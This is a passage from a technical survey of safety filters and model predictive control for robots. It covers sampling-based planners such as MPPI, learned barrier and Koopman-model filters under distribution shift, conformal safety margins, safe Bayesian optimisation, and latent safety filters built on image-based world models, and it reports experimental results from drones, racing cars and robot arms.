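The latents of world models have far more dimensions than any of these systems. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) builds a filter on a latent of 544 numbers. A grid with two points for each number would have about 10¹⁶⁴ points, and a degree-6 sum-of-squares program would need a matrix with 27 million rows. Nakamura and colleagues call the exact solution intractable and use reinforcement learning with a discount factor instead. They add that even a perfect solution would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the failure classifier.

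The number of entries in a latent can overstate the difficulty of computing a safe set. The 544 numbers in this example describe a simulated car at constant speed, whose true state is just its position and heading. Latents computed from real images of the car may lie close to a surface with only a few dimensions, and a grid on that surface could be manageable. But nobody has coordinates for the surface, and the world model's predictions can drift away from it. To limit this drift, Nakamura and colleagues started each imagined trajectory from a real observation and stopped it after 25 steps.

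They knew the car's three true state variables, so they could compare their learned safe set with a grid solution. They also applied the method to a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, but had no grid solution for that task.

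## Experiments on planners that only approximately solve the constrained problem

A planner must find a plan that meets the constraints, often within a fraction of a second. The theorems cover only plans that do meet them. In practice a solver may stop early, get stuck or return an unchecked average of several plans, and the machine can then enter its failure set even if the model is accurate and the safe set is correct.

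### Solvers that follow gradients

A gradient-based solver improves an initial guess step by step, using the slopes of the objective and the constraints. The intermediate guesses often break the constraints. In the earlier reactor example, the planner minimises (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. One standard method adds λ(x − 1) to the objective, finds the x that minimises the sum, and then increases λ by the remaining violation, x − 1. Starting from λ = 0, it produces x = 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. Each round halves the violation, so a controller that runs out of time after three increases in λ executes a plan that is still 0.125 over the limit.

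Faster solvers can have the same problem. *ROTEC* (2022), a paper on controllers with limited computing power, notes that the intermediate results of primal-dual interior-point methods, which are fast and widely used, may violate the constraints.

Many solvers also replace curved constraints with straight-line approximations. Suppose a car is 40 metres from a wall and can brake at 5 m/s², so its speed must satisfy v² ≤ 400 for it to stop in time. A solver whose current guess is 10 m/s replaces v² with 20v − 100, which has the same value and slope at that speed. The approximate constraint allows 25 m/s, but the car would need 62.5 metres to stop from there. A solver that ends after this first round still reports that it has met its constraint, because it has met the approximate one. Repeating the approximation at 25 m/s lowers the limit to 20.5 m/s, and a third round brings it very close to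 the correct 20.

Constraints can also fail between time steps. At 20 m/s with half-second steps, the predicted positions are ten metres apart, so a post can stand between two of them without violating any constraint the solver checks. Shorter steps reduce the risk but require more computation, while enlarging the obstacles reduces it but leaves less usable space.

A solver can also settle in a local minimum, where every small change makes the plan worse although a very different plan would be better. *SIT-LMPC* (Zang, Amine and colleagues, 2026) simulated a point mass that had to pass a round obstacle. The gradient-based planner settled on a slower route than two sampling-based planners, but all three avoided the obstacle. A local minimum is more dangerous when the solver is still trying to reduce a violation. If its first guess goes through the exact centre of a post, moving slightly left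 or right helps equally, so the slope is zero. The solver may then report that no acceptable plan exists, even though there is one on either side.

### Keeping the last feasible plan

The classical remedy is to start from the shifted plan in the proof of recursive feasibility. The solver searches for a better plan until the deadline, and the controller checks the result against all the constraints. If the result fails, the controller executes the first action of the shifted plan instead. *Suboptimal nonlinear model predictive control with input move-blocking* (2021) uses this fallback to fix the computing time in advance without losing stability. *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) bases its feasibility and stability arguments on the same shifted plan, including those for suboptimal solutions.

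The fallback becomes less reliable if the controller uses it repeatedly. After ten failures in a row, the machine is executing actions chosen ten steps ago, and the controller has not corrected for any disturbance since. *Practical Considerations for Implementing Robust-to-Early Termination Model Predictive Control* (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, 2025) warns of this loss of feedback and studies a solver that should need the fallback less often. The solver starts from the shifted plan and adds a barrier term that pushes the search away from the constraints, so every intermediate plan is feasible and the controller can stop the solver at any time.

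That property holds exactly only if the search moves continuously, but a computer searches in discrete steps, which can cross a constraint. *Implementing Optimization-Based Control Tasks in Cyber-Physical Systems With Limited Computing Capacity* (2022) used steps small enough to preserve the property approximately. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh instead adjust the size of each step and derive a condition under which the search stays feasible. Their analysis covers linear systems with linear constraints, and they tested the method on a small drone.

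### How sampling-based planners work

Sampling-based planners need no gradients, so they can use a neural network or a physics simulator as the model and accept penalties that jump suddenly. The most widely used is model predictive path integral control (MPPI). Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, describes it in three steps:

1. Draw K action sequences at random from a bell curve centred on the previous plan.
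2. Simulate each sequence with the model and calculate its cost J.
3. Average the sequences, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−J/λ).

The machine executes the first action of the average, and the planner shifts the rest forward as the centre for the next round.

The temperature λ determines how strongly the average favours low-cost plans. Suppose three plans have costs of 1, 2 and 12, and the third cost includes a safety penalty of 10. With λ = 1, their weights are 73, 27 and 0.001 per cent. With λ = 10, they are 45, 40 and 15 per cent, so the unsafe plan substantially influences what the machine does.

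The cross-entropy method also draws and simulates random sequences, but it keeps only a fixed number with the lowest costs. It fits a new bell curve to these, draws again from that curve, and repeats for several rounds. The machine usually executes the first action of the final mean, although some versions use the best single sample. Honda lists two well-known reinforcement-learning methods, PETS and TD-MPC, among those that use one of these two algorithms to plan with learned models.

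### When breaking a constraint pays

Both algorithms usually handle a state constraint by adding a penalty to the cost. Suppose a planner for a racing car adds 1,000 for each predicted step off the track, with ten steps per second. At 20 m/s, cutting a corner across four metres of grass takes two steps and adds 2,000. If the shortcut reduces the task cost by 2,500, its total cost is lower and the planner selects it. Counting steps also reduces the penalty at higher speeds, since at 40 m/s the car crosses the same grass in one step.

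A larger penalty fixes this example, but the exact-penalty results already showed that the required size depends on the task. Yin and colleagues point out that, with random samples, a very large penalty also reduces the weight of every unsafe sample almost to zero, so the planner wastes the computation it used on those samples. If most samples are unsafe, its estimate of the best plan then depends on very few of them.

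### When no sample is safe

If every sample breaks the constraint and incurs the same penalty C, each weight contains the same factor exp(−C/λ). The factor cancels when the planner scales the weights to add up to one, so the task cost alone determines the plan. The penalty also has no effect in the cross-entropy method, because adding the same number to every cost leaves the ranking unchanged. If the penalty grows with the depth of the violation, the planner can still favour the sample with the smallest violation, but, as Honda notes, the resulting plan will still be infeasible.

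A planner that samples plans at random can miss every safe plan even when some exist. If 1 per cent of random plans are safe, 100 samples will miss all of them 37 per cent of the time. *C-Free-Uniform* (2025) points out that penalties do not change where the planner draws its samples, which is inefficient in cluttered spaces.

A randomly sampled plan is less likely to be safe over a longer horizon. Yin and colleagues analyse a problem in which half of the possible actions are safe at each step, so only one random plan in 32,768 is safe over 15 steps. A planner with 1,000 samples would have about a 3 per cent chance of finding one. A designer who lengthens the horizon to detect danger earlier may therefore need many more samples to find a plan that avoids it.

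### When safe plans average to a crash

Suppose a post extends one metre to either side of a vehicle's path. Half of the sampled plans pass two metres to the left of its centre and half pass two metres to the right. All of them are safe and equally good under the planner's objective. If the vehicle's sideways movement is proportional to its steering, the average plan goes straight into the post. The average plan clears the post only if at least 75 per cent of the weight is on one side.

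Yin and colleagues prove that the average is safe if the set of safe action sequences is convex, meaning that every mixture of two safe sequences is also safe. They call this assumption unrealistic for obstacle avoidance.

The failure is less common than the example suggests, because MPPI draws new samples around its previous plan, which usually favours one side. Honda adds that the samples tend to settle on one side as the vehicle gets closer, but that this may take too long when obstacles move. Some planners therefore group similar samples and average only within a group. Choosing the best-scoring sample also avoids the problem, but that sample often passes close to an obstacle. In simulated races, Zang and colleagues found that a cross-entropy planner of this kind crashed frequently, which they attribute mainly to small disturbances pushing the car over a limit that its plan had barely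 met.

### Tests on the AutoRally car

Yin and colleagues tested their planner, NS-MPPI, on AutoRally, a one-fifth-scale racing car. NS-MPPI adds two things to MPPI. The first is the learned barrier, which accounts for dangers beyond the horizon and for the limits of the steering and brakes. The second is a check at every predicted step, which moves samples that have become unsafe to the state of one that is still safe. In the example where half of the actions are safe, 30 samples would all fail at the same step only about one time in a billion.

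The comparison included standard MPPI, the cross-entropy method and Shield-MPPI, an earlier planner whose barrier depends on distance and ignores the control limits. In one simulation on a laptop processor, each planner used 30 samples, a 15-step horizon and a target speed of 12 m/s. Touching the edge of the track counted as a collision, and leaving the track completely counted as a crash.

| Planner | Crash rate | Collision rate | Control updates per second |
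|---|---|---|---|
| NS-MPPI | 4% | 6% | 74 |
| Shield-MPPI | 46% | 70% | 107 |
| Standard MPPI | 98% | 100% | 130 |
| Cross-entropy method | 100% | 100% | 88 |

Thirty samples are very few for MPPI, which often uses thousands, and earlier work used target speeds of at most 9 m/s. The bottom two rows therefore show how these planners behave under severe limits and are weak evidence of their usual performance. When the simulation included random disturbances, every planner touched the edge in nearly every run, but NS-MPPI's crash rate stayed near zero.

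Adding only the resampling to Shield-MPPI cut the samples it needed for the same level of safety from 190 to 40. In a simulated drone flight through a narrow corridor, only NS-MPPI avoided crashes at every horizon tested. With a horizon of ten steps, the drone using NS-MPPI began to descend before any predicted state touched an obstacle, while the one using Shield-MPPI kept flying towards the obstacle. At long horizons NS-MPPI remained safe but got the drone through the corridor less often, because its estimate of the best plan became noisier.

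On the real car, Yin and colleagues deliberately used bad cost functions. One rewarded unsafe states. Standard MPPI drove to the nearest boundary and crashed, and Shield-MPPI crashed at the first turn. NS-MPPI completed ten laps without a collision, though the car swerved visibly because the cost function rewarded moving towards the edge. Another cost function set an unsafe target speed, which made the obstacle penalties small by comparison. Standard MPPI crashed at the second turn and Shield-MPPI at the seventh, while NS-MPPI had no accidents.

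These tests support keeping the safety condition separate from the task objective. NS-MPPI moves unsafe samples before it compares costs, so a reward for crashing has little effect as long as some samples remain safe. But the result depends on the learned barrier being accurate on this track. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that neither the barrier nor the averaged plan has a guarantee.

### Weighting samples by predicted safety

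*BC-MPPI* (Ezeji, Ziegltrum and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the weight of each sampled plan by a learned probability that the plan meets the constraints, so a plan with a 1 per cent chance of being safe keeps a hundredth of its weight. A Bayesian neural network trained on 1,000 simulated flights estimates these probabilities and its own uncertainty.

In simulations of a quadrotor with 3 to 15 obstacles, MPPI with a fixed penalty of 1,000 never reached the target and collided more often as the number of obstacles grew. A version that rejected unsafe samples did better, but still collided more often than BC-MPPI in the most complex scenes. Ezeji and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are inadequate. The evidence for this is weak, because a planner that fails even in simple scenes may just have a badly chosen penalty.

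It is also unclear how much the learned probabilities contributed. On held-out data, the network explained only 8 per cent of the variation in constraint violations, and any bound on risk calculated from its probabilities is only as reliable as the network. The weighting also does not solve the averaging problem, since plans that pass a post on opposite sides can each have a high probability of being safe even when their average hits the post.

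Two planners for groups of robots instead change the bell curve they sample actions from. *Decentralized Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance with Model Predictive Path Integral* (2025) shifts and narrows the curve until a sampled action is safe with at least a chosen probability. That probability is the product of three confidence levels, so setting each to 99 per cent gives about 97 per cent. *CoRL-MPPI* (2025) uses the same approach. Both planners express collision avoidance as linear limits on velocity, so an average of actions that all meet the limits also meets them. The guarantee for sampled actions depends on these limits and the assumed bell curves being correct.

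### Choosing the penalty at every step

Zang and colleagues' planner, SIT-LMPC, learns from repeated laps and chooses its penalty weights afresh at each step:

1. It draws and simulates one set of action sequences.
2. For each of many randomly chosen penalty weights, it calculates the MPPI average and the trajectory that average would produce.
3. It keeps the averages that meet the constraints and end in the region spanned by states from earlier successful laps.
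4. It executes the cheapest of these. If there are none, it executes the average with the smallest total violation.

The planner therefore detects when an average would hit an obstacle, provided the model predicts the collision. It also no longer needs one weight that suits every situation. In simulated races, a fixed low penalty was unsafe and a fixed high penalty was slow. The adaptive version stayed on the track for 150 laps in each of five runs. If those 750 laps were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.4 per cent per lap, at 95 per cent confidence.

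On a real one-fifth-scale car with an imperfect model, SIT-LMPC started from laps of about 52 seconds and raised the average speed by 75 per cent, to 3.5 m/s, while remaining safe. A cross-entropy planner with a constant high penalty did not converge without crashing.

Zang and colleagues give no safety theorem. The region in step 3 acts as a terminal set, but it includes mixtures of states from earlier laps, and in a nonlinear system a state between two safe states may not be safe. When no average passes the check, the planner executes a plan already found to violate a constraint.

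### Filtering every sample and the final action

*Exact-Safe MPPI* (Coker and Cui, 2026) provides a proof for its planner, which passes every sampled action through a control-barrier filter during the simulation, so the predicted trajectories include the filter's corrections. The planner then filters the averaged action before the machine executes it, which prevents an unsafe average from reaching the motors.

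The theorem states that the machine never leaves a certified safe set if it starts inside. It assumes that:

- the model is exact and the action enters it linearly;
- the filter always has a solution near the safe set, even when several constraints apply at once;
- the filter's output stays bounded;
- the filter acts continuously in time.

The second assumption is the hardest to check, because two barriers that are each valid can require incompatible actions. The filter enforces every barrier whose value is close to the smallest value. In simulations with nine constraints, it had no violations in 400 runs, whereas a version that enforced only the barrier with the smallest value had some.

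An earlier method combined all the barriers into one smooth function, which is lower than the smallest barrier. Where two barriers are equal, the difference is ln 2/ρ, where ρ controls the smoothing. In one gap between two obstacles, both barriers equaled 0.606. With ρ = 1, the smooth function was 0.606 − 0.693 = −0.087, so the filter treated an open gap as closed. The theory predicted a closed gap in 1,050 runs, and none of them got through. More samples could not have helped. Increasing ρ reopens the gap, but very large values caused numerical errors. In the tests with nine constraints, there were 34 violations at ρ = 200 and 53 at ρ = 1,000.

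Coker and Cui recorded no violations in 4,950 runs through such gaps, including those with the smooth function. All the runs were simulated with a known model, so they do not test the filter against model error. The theorem also does not cover the finite time steps that any computer uses. With steps of two milliseconds, the executed trajectories stayed inside the certified set, but Coker and Cui leave a guarantee for such implementations to future work.

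## Experiments on learned safety filters outside their training data

Coker and Cui tested their filtered planner with a model they knew to be correct. A filter with a learned model can pass every test on the data used to build it and still fail when the controller, the machine or the surroundings change. Drones, vehicles and simulated robots are useful for studying such failures because researchers can usually measure their state directly and compare it with the model's predictions.

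### A drone model with one motor reversed

Kushwaha and Biron studied filters that use Koopman models. A Koopman model adds quantities calculated from the measured position and speed, so that the next values are approximately a linear function of the current values and the action. The barrier filter can then still solve a small quadratic program, with a margin for the model's error.

Kushwaha and Biron set this margin to cover 95 per cent of the errors in held-out data. It covered 94 to 96 per cent of steps in new episodes of the policy that had collected the data. They then tested it on policies trained later by reinforcement learning. For one that had to hold a simulated quadrotor steady, the margin covered only 3 per cent of steps. Coverage was lowest for the policies whose actions differed most from those in the data.

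The cause was the same as in the earlier example of the driver who always brakes in proportion to speed. A trained policy had flown the quadrotor with a little random noise added to its commands, so only about 3 per cent of the variation in the commands was independent of the state. In the three-dimensional quadrotor model, the estimated effects of the four motors on vertical speed were wrong by +37, +352, +92 and −238 per cent. The last error reverses the sign of the effect, so the model predicted that more thrust from that motor would push the quadrotor down. A filter that relies on such a model to keep the quadrotor above a minimum height may reduce thrust when it should increase it.

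Kushwaha and Biron repeated the process with stronger random commands (0.3 instead of 0.02 to 0.05 on a normalised scale). The errors in the motor effects shrank to between −25 and +12 per cent. The table shows the percentage of steps on which the margin covered the model's error for the median and worst policies. Walker and HalfCheetah are simulated two-legged robots with a speed limit.

| Task | Weak noise: median | Weak noise: worst | Strong noise: median | Strong noise: worst |
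|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor in 2D, holding position | 72 | 3 | 96 | 18 |
| Quadrotor in 2D, following a path | 54 | 18 | 88 | 39 |
| Quadrotor in 3D, holding position | 80 | 10 | 96 | 85 |
| Quadrotor in 3D, following a path | 31 | 15 | 93 | 78 |
| Walker | 23 | 7 | 64 | 29 |
| HalfCheetah | 18 | under 1 | 53 | 2 |

The worst remaining quadrotor results came from policies that pushed the motors to their limits. On the running robots, coverage stayed well below target, probably because the Koopman model poorly describes the impact of feet on the ground. Stronger noise also made the quadrotor more likely to lose control while collecting data, which matters little in a simulator but could destroy a real drone.

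### Why recalibration was not enough

Kushwaha and Biron kept the faulty model and recalculated the margin from its errors on the new policy. Coverage recovered, but the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13. For the altitude limit in one quadrotor task, the margin became larger than the biggest correction the motors could make in one step, so the filter often cannot meet its own condition. A larger margin also does not correct the reversed motor.

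A controller with low coverage can still be safe, because an error matters only when the machine is close to a limit. The quadrotors were close to a limit on at most 3 per cent of steps, and their policies later passed a safety test with no margin. Walker was close to its speed limit on 69 per cent of steps and HalfCheetah on 99 per cent, because the reward encouraged them to run as fast as possible. For these robots, Kushwaha and Biron adjusted the margin continually during training, with a rule similar to the adaptive conformal one. This reduced the share of steps over the speed limit from 31.9 to 2.4 per cent on Walker and from 72.3 per cent to zero on HalfCheetah.

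The main remedy was to test the complete system on fresh episodes, allowing at most 5 per cent of them to be unsafe, at 95 per cent confidence. Of 120 policies trained by standard methods without a filter, 78 passed as they were, and 114 passed when the filter was added after training. Five of the six that still failed were quadrotor policies trained without any safety penalty. Every policy that passed stayed within the 5 per cent limit in 200 further episodes.

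### Failures that a better model would not prevent

These certificates apply only to the conditions tested. When Kushwaha and Biron made the 3D quadrotor 5 per cent heavier, it fell below its minimum height in every episode. Its motors can vary their thrust by only 10 per cent either side of the level needed to hover, so the extra weight used up half of the spare upward thrust.

To check whether the learned model caused the failures, a further test replaced it with the simulator's own equations for the standard quadrotor, whose errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller. The heavier quadrotor still failed every time. A one-step delay in carrying out actions still caused failures in at least 93 per cent of episodes on the cart-and-pole tasks. When the quadrotor was 5 per cent lighter, however, it broke a protected limit in 26 per cent of position-holding episodes with the learned model and in 4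 per cent with the physical equations.

Kushwaha and Biron attribute the heavier quadrotor's failures to its added weight and limited thrust, but another of their tests suggests that the margin was also too small. When they certified the same policies on a random mixture of disturbances that included the extra weight, most of the required margins were two to eight times as large. With these margins, at most 16 per cent of the heavier quadrotor's episodes were unsafe, compared with all of them before. The motors therefore had enough thrust in most cases, and the original margin failed because its calibration data came only from a quadrotor of standard weight. Kushwaha and Biron could calibrate the larger margins only because they had thought of testing a heavier quadrotor.

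Increasing the filter's margin for model error did not help a simulated robot that had to run along a narrow corridor. The robot had to turn before it could drive away from a wall, but the filter considered only one step at a time. The filter's model was accurate, and its margins covered at least 97 per cent of errors even on unfamiliar policies. Yet 26 per cent of episodes were unsafe, compared with 16 per cent for an unfiltered policy trained with an automatically adjusted penalty. Margins up to eight times larger only led the filter to require corrections that the robot could not make in one step.

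Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, tested a filter that looks further ahead by checking, before each action, whether a four-legged robot could still stop without hitting anything. The filter uses a simple hand-built model of the robot's movement, so the test changes the surroundings but not the model. Cinun and Hu trained policies on five obstacle maps and ran 500 episodes on each of three new ones. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the robot reached its goal.

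| Filter | Slightly changed map | Moderately changed map | Greatly changed map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that the robot can still stop | 98.8 | 88.6 | 61.4 |
| Checks current state only, solved by quadratic program | 58.8 | 43.2 | 18.0 |
| Checks current state only, solved by formula | 69.0 | 48.4 | 33.8 |

Every unsuccessful episode with the stopping check ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall. The filter's proof applies to a simplified robot moving on a flat surface under continuous control, but the simulated robot has legs and receives a new command ten times a second. The results also depend heavily on the policy. When Cinun and Hu kept the same filter but trained the policy with a cruder approximation of its effect, success on the hardest map fell from 61.4 to 6.2 per cent. A filter that worked as its theorem describes would have prevented collisions with either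 policy. On a real robot, the full method reached the goal in 73 per cent of 30 trials on one obstacle layout and 77 per cent of 30 on another.

### Limits without a barrier

A filter protects only the limits written into it. In Kushwaha and Biron's standard tests on the 3D quadrotor, their main method never broke a protected limit. But the quadrotor exceeded some other limit, on speed, tilt or rotation, on 6.3 per cent of steps when holding position and 12.6 per cent when following a path. A policy trained without regard for safety did so about as often.

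Adding a penalty for all the limits during training removed these violations without causing any violations of the protected limits. The training algorithm adjusted the penalty's weight automatically. A fixed weight was difficult to choose. One-tenth of the standard weight was enough for the quadrotors, but it left 26 and 56 per cent of episodes unsafe on the two cart-and-pole tasks. Ten times the standard weight made the cart-and-pole tasks safe but reduced the reward on the quadrotor tasks by 44 to 61 per cent. A filter for the limits that engineers can express as barriers, combined with a learned penalty for the rest, worked better here than either alone. The penalty still limits violations only on average, so it does not guarantee safety at any single step.

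The current version of the study replaces an earlier one, most of which Kushwaha and Biron withdrew after auditing it. They had reported no violations on the cart-and-pole tasks, but a corrected evaluation of the earlier method found violations on about 14 per cent of steps. They had also reported a 96.8 per cent reduction in violations for a quadrotor following a path. However, the benchmark software had started many of those episodes outside the permitted tilt without warning, and the path required the quadrotor to exceed its speed limit on 41 per cent of steps. They also withdrew their conformal safety theorems, which assume exchangeability, because training a new policy breaks that assumption. The revised method has no violations on the cart-and-pole tasks in the corrected tests, all of which are simulations.

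### Error bounds by rule of thumb

A similar gap between proof and practice appeared earlier in safe Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a machine by trial and error while trying to avoid dangerous settings. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and tests a new setting only if the lower edge of the error band around its predicted result is still safe. The safety guarantee requires scaling the band's width by a multiplier that depends on B, an assumed upper limit on the unknown function's norm.

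Many users replaced this multiplier with a rule of thumb. Fiedler and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that this removes the guarantee and can cause real violations. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on the same function, each time from a random safe starting point. The function sometimes left the error band, and the algorithm sometimes tested unsafe settings, even though the problem was fairly easy.

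They proposed calculating the proper multiplier instead, which restores the proof but still requires a valid B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that setting B too small also led to significant violations in experiments. It concludes that SafeOpt and similar algorithms cannot currently ensure safety in practice while they depend on such a bound. It presents an alternative, LoSBO, which relies for safety on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function changes. Engineers may find this limit easier to judge than a norm, although test data cannot confirm it either.

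Other researchers have tried to estimate B from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this separately for different regions, so the algorithm can explore more freely where the function is smooth. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves safety for the complete algorithm, whereas earlier work gave only a statistical guarantee for the estimate.

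### When more caution does not help

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, found that widening a filter's margin did not steadily reduce failures in a simulated overtaking test. A wider margin should reduce failures because the filter switches to its backup policy earlier. In the test, which uses a system with ten state variables, a car has to pass a slower vehicle and avoid an oncoming one, but its main controller ignores both.

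They trained five safety value functions, each with its own backup policy, which differed only in their random starting weights. For each one, they used 10,000 simulated states to measure how far the predicted safety exceeded what the backup policy actually achieved. Conformal calibration turned these differences into a margin. At a target error rate of 6 per cent, they recorded these failures in 50 trials:

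| Controller | Margin | Failures in 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 23 |
| Filter 1 | 1.61 | 4 |
| Filter 2 | 2.37 | 11 |
| Filter 3 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Filter 4 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Filter 5 | 1.16 | 3 |
| All five combined | – | 2 |

The filter with the widest margin failed most often, and the one with the narrowest margin failed least often. When Tabbara and colleagues varied the target error rate for each filter, stricter targets did not consistently produce fewer failures. They point out that 50 trials are too few to reveal small differences. They also suspect distribution shift. During training, the backup policy took control only when the car was about to become unsafe. A more cautious filter switches to the backup policy while the other vehicles are still far away, and the policy may behave unpredictably in these unfamiliar states.

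The second filter may instead have failed because its backup policy was badly trained. That would also explain its wide margin, which means that the policy often did worse than predicted. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to test the same backup policy from early and late starting points.

Combining the filters mainly protected against relying on a bad one. The combined filter allows an action if its value under any of the five filters is still safe after subtracting that filter's margin. Otherwise, it uses the backup policy of the filter with the highest value after subtraction. The combined filter failed twice, while the separate filters failed about four times on average and the best of them failed once.

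Huriot and colleagues instead used the adaptive conformal rule to adjust the margin while the system was running. In one simulation, a car trained at constant speed was subjected to random changes in speed and steering. They compared their method with a fixed threshold over 16 runs of about 600 steps each. With both disturbances, their method reduced the number of steps rated unsafe from 3.4 to 2.4 per run. In a harder driving task with 1,000 steps per run, it reduced the number from 140 to between 20 and 54, depending on the target error rate.

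Huriot and colleagues counted steps as unsafe when the learned value function gave them a low score, rather than counting collisions, so an error in that function can hide failures from both the filter and the test. Both tasks also used camera images, which add their own errors. The results show that an adaptive margin can keep the learned score higher, but they are weak evidence that it prevents accidents.

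### Keeping plans where the models agree

A filter can also try to avoid unfamiliar states before it reaches them. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, developed a predictive filter called UPSi that uses an ensemble of neural networks. Each network predicts the next state and the amount of random noise in it. For each state variable, UPSi calculates

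noise variance / (noise variance + variance between the networks' predictions).

If the noise variance is 0.04 and the variance between the networks is 0.01, the ratio of noise variance to total variance is 0.8. UPSi accepts a plan only if the average ratio stays above a threshold close to 1 at every step. This prevents the planner from exploiting errors in regions where the networks disagree.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that UPSi's predicted range contains every state the system could reach, provided the ensemble has negligible bias wherever its networks agree. The networks in the earlier example, trained only on dry roads, would break this assumption on ice. In a test on a cart-pole system, the predicted range contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories, but the networks had ample data and the researchers supplied the required constants.

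The main experiments tested filters on a pendulum, a cart and pole, and a drone with 12 state variables while a learner explored beyond its initial data. UPSi had substantially fewer failures than an earlier neural-network filter that lacked the agreement condition, particularly on the cart and the drone. The learners received about as much reward with a filter as without one.

Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that the simplifications in this practical version break the formal guarantees. It leaves out the allowance for linearization error and estimates its terminal set from earlier states. If it cannot find a plan, it follows the last acceptable one, and when that plan runs out, it executes the learner's own action without checking it. The experiments therefore support the agreement condition as a useful precaution but do not test the theorem as a whole.

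### Shift caused by the filter's corrections

A safety filter can cause distribution shift for the policy it corrects, even if the filter's model is accurate. Each correction moves the machine away from the path the policy would have taken. If the policy was trained only on successful direct movements, it may not produce suitable actions from the new position.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a real robot arm. Vision-language-action (VLA) models are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Huang and colleagues trained two, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, to put a sponge in a basket and to close a drawer. They then placed an obstacle in the direct path. A barrier filter enclosed the gripper and the obstacle in simple shapes, calculated the distance between the shapes, and corrected any movement that would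 bring them together. The table shows the percentage of 20 attempts in which the robot completed the task, whether or not it hit the obstacle.

| Training data and filter | π0.5: sponge | π0.5: drawer | GR00T: sponge | GR00T: drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct movements, no filter | 30 | 45 | 35 | 70 |
| Direct movements, filter | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Varied paths without obstacles in the way, filter | 65 | 75 | 75 | 70 |
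| Several ways around an obstacle, filter | 75 | 90 | 75 | 90 |

The robot hit the obstacle in every attempt without the filter and in none of the 240 attempts with it. If the filtered attempts were independent, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But π0.5 trained on direct movements almost never finished its task once the filter began to correct it. With the filter, GR00T finished one task slightly more often and the other much less often.

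Each training set contained the same number of demonstrations, so the improvement in the last two rows came from their variety. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the policy having learned to finish the task from a wider range of positions. The varied demonstrations probably also reduced the number of corrections. On the sponge task, π0.5 trained on varied paths avoided the obstacle in 80 per cent of attempts without a filter, so it was often already taking a curved route. With unfamiliar obstacles, that figure fell to 50 per cent, while the robot with the filter still had no collisions.

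## Experiments on safety filters inside image-based world models

The barrier filter on the sponge-moving robot arm calculated distances between simple shapes. Such distances can't determine whether an open bag will spill its sweets, because that depends on how the bag folds and where the sweets lie inside it. A latent safety filter learns to recognise and predict such failures from camera images. It can fail if the world model predicts wrongly or if the latent representation leaves out the hazard.

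### Building a latent safety filter

Nakamura and colleagues build the filter in four stages:

1. A world model, made up of an encoder and a latent dynamics model, learns from recorded images and actions.
2. A classifier ℓ learns from labelled images to give a negative score to latents in which a failure is visible, such as sweets on the table, and a positive score to the rest.
3. Reinforcement learning estimates a safety value function V and a backup policy from imagined trajectories, meaning trajectories simulated by the world model. It uses the discounted equation for the safety value, with the classifier's score ℓ(z) in place of the physical margin.
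4. In use, the backup policy takes over whenever V at the predicted next latent is not above a small threshold.

The classifier alone would react too late. In one simulated task, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In a failed run, the value function was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier's score turned negative only at step 28, when they had fallen.

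The policy that chose the robot's actions in this task was trained with a penalty for toppling blocks, but it still toppled them in 18 of 50 runs. With the latent filter, it toppled blocks in 10 runs and completed the other 40. Chance could explain part of that difference. A rival filter, which estimated the probability of failure, reduced the number of runs with toppled blocks to 11 at its stricter setting but left 35 runs unfinished.

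Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real arm with an open bag of Skittles. They had 1,300 recorded trajectories, including 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill. A policy that lifted the bag by the wrong end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four runs spilled a single sweet. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from stiffer bags of M&M's. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder encoded the M&M's bags as similar to Skittles bags, while the dynamics model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

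### Imagined escapes from danger

A latent filter can protect only against outcomes that its world model can predict, so the training data must include some failures. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) illustrate this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* with a simulated car that had to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The training data contained no examples of the car entering the rectangle. When the world model predicted a path into the rectangle, the imagined car suddenly jumped to a safe position outside it.

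Researchers call such false predictions hallucinations. This one is especially dangerous for a filter because a value function trained on it would rate driving into the rectangle as safe. It is also hard to detect from the predicted latent, which looks like an ordinary safe state. In a related test, Seo and colleagues removed all failures from the training data and added a detector for unfamiliar predictions. The resulting filter recognised 56 per cent of unsafe states when the detector examined only the predicted latent, and 87 per cent when the same kind of detector examined the current latent and action together.

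Their own method, UNISafe, uses an ensemble of networks that each predict the next latent and the amount of random noise in it. It defines the uncertainty u as

u = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions,

where entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks predict the same noisy outcome, the two terms cancel and u is zero. If each network confidently predicts a different outcome, u is large.

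UNISafe then replaces the classifier's score with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

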